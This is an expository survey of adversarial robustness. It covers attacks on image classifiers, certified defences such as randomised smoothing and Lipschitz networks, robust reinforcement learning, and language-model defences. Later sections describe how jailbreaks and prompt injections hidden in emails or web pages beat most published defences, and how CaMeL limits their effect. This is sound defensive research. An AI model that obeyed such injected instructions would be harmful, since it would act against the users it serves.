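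A fault-tolerant circuit also receives its input in encoded form, while the photographs a network classifies are unencoded. Photographs are naturally redundant, though, so changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of a dog. The norm-bounded model relies on this redundancy. A classifier can be correct and ε-robust on all the data only if inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, as codewords are.

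### Learning from examples alone

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that a learner can learn almost nothing robustly without assumptions about the data. In their setting, inputs are strings of n bits, and an unknown rule c gives each string its correct label. The learner sees randomly drawn strings with their labels and produces its own rule h. The adversary then flips up to ρ bits of a new string x to produce a string z.

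Gourdeau and colleagues compare two definitions of an error. Under the more popular one, the adversary wins if h(z) differs from c(x), the correct label of the original string. Under the other, it wins if h(z) differs from c(z), the correct label of the altered string. If c is the parity of some of the bits, flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so under the first definition even the true rule fails on every input. They therefore use the second, under which the true rule never fails.

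One flip is still enough for a negative result. Suppose the true rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and these two bits are equal throughout the data, so the examples look the same under both rules. Without an adversary, a learner can pick either rule and never make a mistake. But if the adversary flips the first bit, the two rules disagree, so the learned rule h must disagree with one of them. Because the adversary can do this to every input, h fails on at least half of the inputs for at least one of the two rules, no matter how many examples or how much computing power the learner has.

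Their theorem extends this to every family of rules except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that give opposite answers on every input. For any other family, no learner can use a polynomial number of examples to guarantee robustness to one flipped bit under every data distribution.

The theorem means that any guarantee for a learner has to include an assumption about the data. It does not rule out robust image recognition, because photographs do not come from the worst possible distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues next assume that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor, and study rules such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 are all 1". A learner can learn these rules if the adversary's budget grows in proportion to log n. If the budget grows faster, learning takes more than a polynomial number of examples, even when the strings are uniformly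 random.

For example, suppose a rule requires 40 particular bits out of 1,000 to be 1. A random string satisfies it about once in 10¹² tries, so a learner with a million examples almost certainly sees only examples labeled 0 and cannot tell which bits matter. But a typical string already has about 20 of the 40 bits right, so an adversary with 20 flips can reach a string labeled 1 from more than half of all inputs, and the learner cannot know where these strings are. An adversary with a much smaller budget could seldom reach them. It could still reach strings that satisfy shorter rules, but those appear in the examples often enough for the learner to find the rule. A later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), uses the same definition and again stresses that guarantees for every distribution are impossible.

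### Defences that passed their tests

Most defences have been tested but not proven to work, and a failed attack proves little about attacks that nobody has tried. The standard test computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the network's error fastest, and changes the image in that direction. A defence may pass because there are no adversarial examples nearby, or only because its gradients don't help find them.

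In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the budget set in each defence's own paper. Four of the seven used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

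The two exceptions used adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. This was a real improvement but not a guarantee, because training uses only what the search for attacks finds.

The obvious remedy was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. Many of those tests had reused an attack designed for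 an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

One of the thirteen defences used a layer that keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the output jump, which ruins the gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. Another defence used error-correcting codes, which also protect circuits. In a circuit, the adversary's budget and the wiring limit the number of wrong symbols to what the code can correct, but one small change to a network's input can alter all of its outputs.

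Adversarial training remains the basis of the best tested results. RobustBench is a public ranking of networks tested with a standard set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, and Brau and colleagues put the best tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 74%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench's top-ranked network classifies 42.7% of attacked images and 75.2% of unaltered ones correctly.

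These figures are only upper bounds. The second entry for CIFAR-100 scored 44.8% in the standard test, higher than the leader, but a different attack reduced its score to 42.3%. The tests can also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many comparisons of attacks use mismatched models, unchecked code and unequal amounts of computation.

Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that networks trained to withstand attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classify between 82% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.4% for its reference network without a defence. The loss is still substantial when the defended and undefended networks have the same architecture.

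### Defences of language models

Language models read text, and no norm is a natural measure of how much a text has changed. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Attackers are therefore usually not held to a bound ε and may write whatever they like. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email.

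Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the earlier exercise for these models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked twelve recent defences and got past most of them in more than 90% of attempts. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, because their tests used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were weak or not designed for the defence.

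Two of the defences only change the text around the untrusted material. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request at the end. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues also tested defences that train the model on earlier attacks, and concluded that none of the twelve defences was robust. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

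These percentages do not rank the defences, because each was evaluated with the tests from its own field. A critic might consider it unfair that the attackers had a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware is not secure in the way that encryption is, since breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has. Their results do not settle whether some variant of these defences could work, but the original near-zero rates were no evidence that it would.

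### A guarantee from added noise

It is hard to prove that an existing network is robust. Brau and colleagues note that for a common type of network, deciding whether any input within ε changes the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A designer can instead build a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove.

Randomised smoothing does this for any classifier f. It adds random noise to every pixel many times, lets f classify each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. Formally, the smoothed classifier g(x) is the class that f is most likely to give for x + noise, where the noise in each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

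R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

With two classes, the proof finds the classifier f that is easiest to attack among those that give the right answer for 90% of the noisy copies of x. When the adversary moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst f is right on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and wrong on the other, so every bit of movement carries copies across the boundary. For 90% of the copies to start on the right side, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x. The adversary therefore has to move x by 0.64 before half the copies are on the wrong side. As with Toom's rule, a guarantee for the worst case holds for all the others. The worst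 case also shows that these two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. The defence works because the adversary has to act before the noise is drawn, as in the networks whose members choose random partners after the adversary has moved.

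For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so we have to estimate it from samples, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Large radii also take many samples. Suppose σ = 0.5, all the noisy copies agree, and we accept an error probability of 0.1%. Then a thousand copies certify a radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 certify only about 1.9.

Cohen and colleagues obtained these results in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

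| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify, so later versions use a second network, a denoiser, to remove most of the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits Carlini and colleagues with showing in 2023 that diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are very effective denoisers. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 71%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's errors. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise level, σ, between inputs instead of using the same value for all of them, as the original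 method does.

### A guarantee from the layers

A second kind of construction limits how far errors can grow inside the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network, and a small change to the input doesn't grow as it passes through the layers.

The network gives each class a score and chooses the highest. With an ℓ2 budget, its answer cannot change within a radius of

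(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is about 0.99. Unlike smoothing, this method takes a single run of the network and has no chance of error. However, it is hard to build layers that meet the constraint and still learn well. An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant, but the usual estimate multiplies the constants of all its layers, which typically makes L so large that the radius is useless.

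Until recently, most such networks had at most 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion. These networks use matrices that preserve distances exactly, and they move information around the image by shifting it, which also preserves distances. They have the best certified accuracy of this kind on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, improving on earlier networks by up to 8% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Their performance was still improving with size, unlike that of earlier designs.

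Certified and tested accuracies are hard to compare because the certificates above use the ℓ2 norm and the best-known tests use ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, lets the adversary change every number in an image by up to 8 brightness levels. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a shift of only a third of one level if the adversary changes all 150,000 numbers of an ImageNet picture equally. On CIFAR-10, whose images contain 3,072 numbers, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 1.74 to cover shifts of 8 levels.

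### Are the definitions flawed?

Izza and Marques-Silva argue in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that claims of certified robustness are misleading because no useful classifier can be robust at every input. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between its answers. Arbitrarily close to any input on that boundary are inputs that get a different answer, so the classifier is not ε-robust there for any ε above zero.

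Their simplest example classifies a single number as 1 if it is at least about 0.6946. The training point closest to this threshold is 0.7, so a test on the training data would find the classifier robust for any ε below 0.0054. But at the threshold, the classifier is not robust for any positive ε. They also searched five image networks for pairs of nearby inputs that got different answers. They found such pairs in three networks, even for ε = 0.001, and ran out of time on the other two.

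The mathematics is correct, but it rules out a guarantee that most certificates do not give. A certificate gives a radius for one particular input, and the radius shrinks to zero at the boundary. Published accuracies apply to inputs from a distribution, as in the definition Brau and colleagues use, and do not guarantee a fixed ε everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and object that researchers have to guess the distribution from a tiny sample, that real inputs drift away from it over time, and that unlikely inputs can still occur.

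Their objection matters most when the adversary can choose the original input as well as the change, because it can then always start next to a boundary. Fault-tolerant circuits avoid this problem because every valid input is a codeword, but a photograph classifier has no comparable set of valid inputs.

Certificates also do not show that an answer is right, only that it is stable, as Brau and colleagues acknowledge. A network can be confidently wrong and still receive a large certified radius. *Certified but Fooled* reports invisible changes to ImageNet pictures that produce a wrong answer with a larger certified radius than the original had. This does not contradict the theorem. If the original has radius R and the altered picture has radius R′ for a different class, the two certified regions cannot overlap, so the pictures must be at least R + R′ apart. The adversary has therefore exceeded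 the certified budget, but the certificate on the altered picture does not show this.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that significant problems remain before such methods are useful in real applications. This assessment is fair as long as attackers can exceed the certified radius without anyone noticing. A certificate does establish, as no test can, that no future attack within that radius will change the answer.

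### Agents that act over many steps

So far the adversary has changed one input once. An agent that plays a game or steers a vehicle makes an observation at every step, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its action affects what it observes next. Suppose the adversary adds a change ε_t to the observation at step t. A per-step budget requires ‖ε_t‖ ≤ ε at every step. A total budget B over the episode requires

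√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

With B = 1 and 100 steps, the adversary can make a change of size 0.1 at every step, or one change of size 1 and none at the other steps. In the video game Pong, it would do best to wait until the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

Earlier researchers limited the attack's budget at each step and tried to prove that the attack would not change any of the agent's actions. Their guarantees gave no useful bound on the final reward if even one action might change. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) limit the total budget instead and bound the reward directly, so the agent's actions may change as long as its reward stays high. Their method adds fresh normally distributed noise to each observation before the agent sees it.

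The earlier proof for smoothing does not cover this case. It compares two clouds of noisy inputs that have the same shape and differ only in position, because the adversary chooses δ before the noise is drawn. In a game, the noise at step 1 affects the agent's action, which the adversary sees before choosing its change at step 2. Suppose the adversary changes the second observation only if the first noise value was positive. Half of the combined cloud for the two steps then moves and the other half stays, so the attacked cloud no longer has the original shape.

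Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in two steps. They first show that the adversary gains nothing from its own random choices, since some fixed set of choices does at least as well as the average. They then prove that reacting to earlier steps does not improve the worst case either. Consider every game and agent that reach some goal with probability p when there is noise but no attack. The greatest harm that any adaptive adversary can do to any of them is no more than a very simple adversary can do to the most vulnerable one. The simple adversary spends its whole budget on one number in the first observation. Its cloud has the original shape again, which gives the guarantee

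P(goal reached under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. If an agent wins with probability 0.95 when σ = 0.2, an adversary with B = 0.2 can reduce this to no less than 74%. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the game or the agent.

In experiments with Pong and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average reward guaranteed for smoothed agents was higher than the average reward undefended agents earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did better under attack than guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the guarantee was too cautious or the attack too weak.

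The Pong result was for a single point, which takes about 100 steps. For a full game, they found that the guarantee does not keep up with the number of steps. The reason is clear if the adversary has a budget of ε at every step, as in most of the earlier sections. Over T steps, this amounts to a total budget of ε√T. For an agent that wins 95% of the time without an attack, with σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee is:

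| Steps | Total budget | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 1% |

For any fixed ε above zero, the guarantee becomes vacuous if the game runs long enough. The theorem covers games in which all damage is permanent, so the bound must hold even if the agent never recovers between attacks. It also applies only when the adversary can change the agent's observations but not its weights, calculations or memory of earlier observations.

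### Limiting what untrusted text can do

A language model can also work as an agent, with tools that send emails, edit files or make payments. Nobody has a useful norm for changes to the text it reads, and defences that try to make the model ignore malicious instructions have mostly failed against adaptive attacks. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and limit what can happen as a result.

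CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to the tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, labels every piece of data with its origin, and checks each tool call against a set of policies before carrying it out.

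Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. The program finds the bill, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox, it has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards email. The attacker can still make the second model return a false account number. A policy that allows payments only to accounts the user has approved would block the payment, because the number's label shows that it came from an email.

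For a fixed program, every tool call is guaranteed to be one that the program includes and the policies allow, whatever the untrusted text contains. This holds for texts of any length and any number of attacks, even if the attacker completely controls the second model's answers. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot alter the user's request, the program, the interpreter, the labels or the policies. The design puts the critical instructions where the adversary cannot change them, much as Çapuni and Gács put their error-correcting program in the Turing machine's table.

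The guarantee does not make the results correct. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who wrote the page can make the summary false. In the example, a false amount would go through unless a policy limited it. If the program chooses between two actions based on the text, the attacker can influence which one it takes. The design also cannot handle some requests, such as "do whatever my colleague's message asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the message.

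*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts what the whole system may do. A sandbox that permits email cannot stop an injected instruction from sending private data in a message that looks normal, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in each message came from. The paper also finds a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python. Some Python features, including error handling, make it hard to analyse a program in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper proposes a smaller language designed for security, with bounded loops and only simple, explicit conditions.
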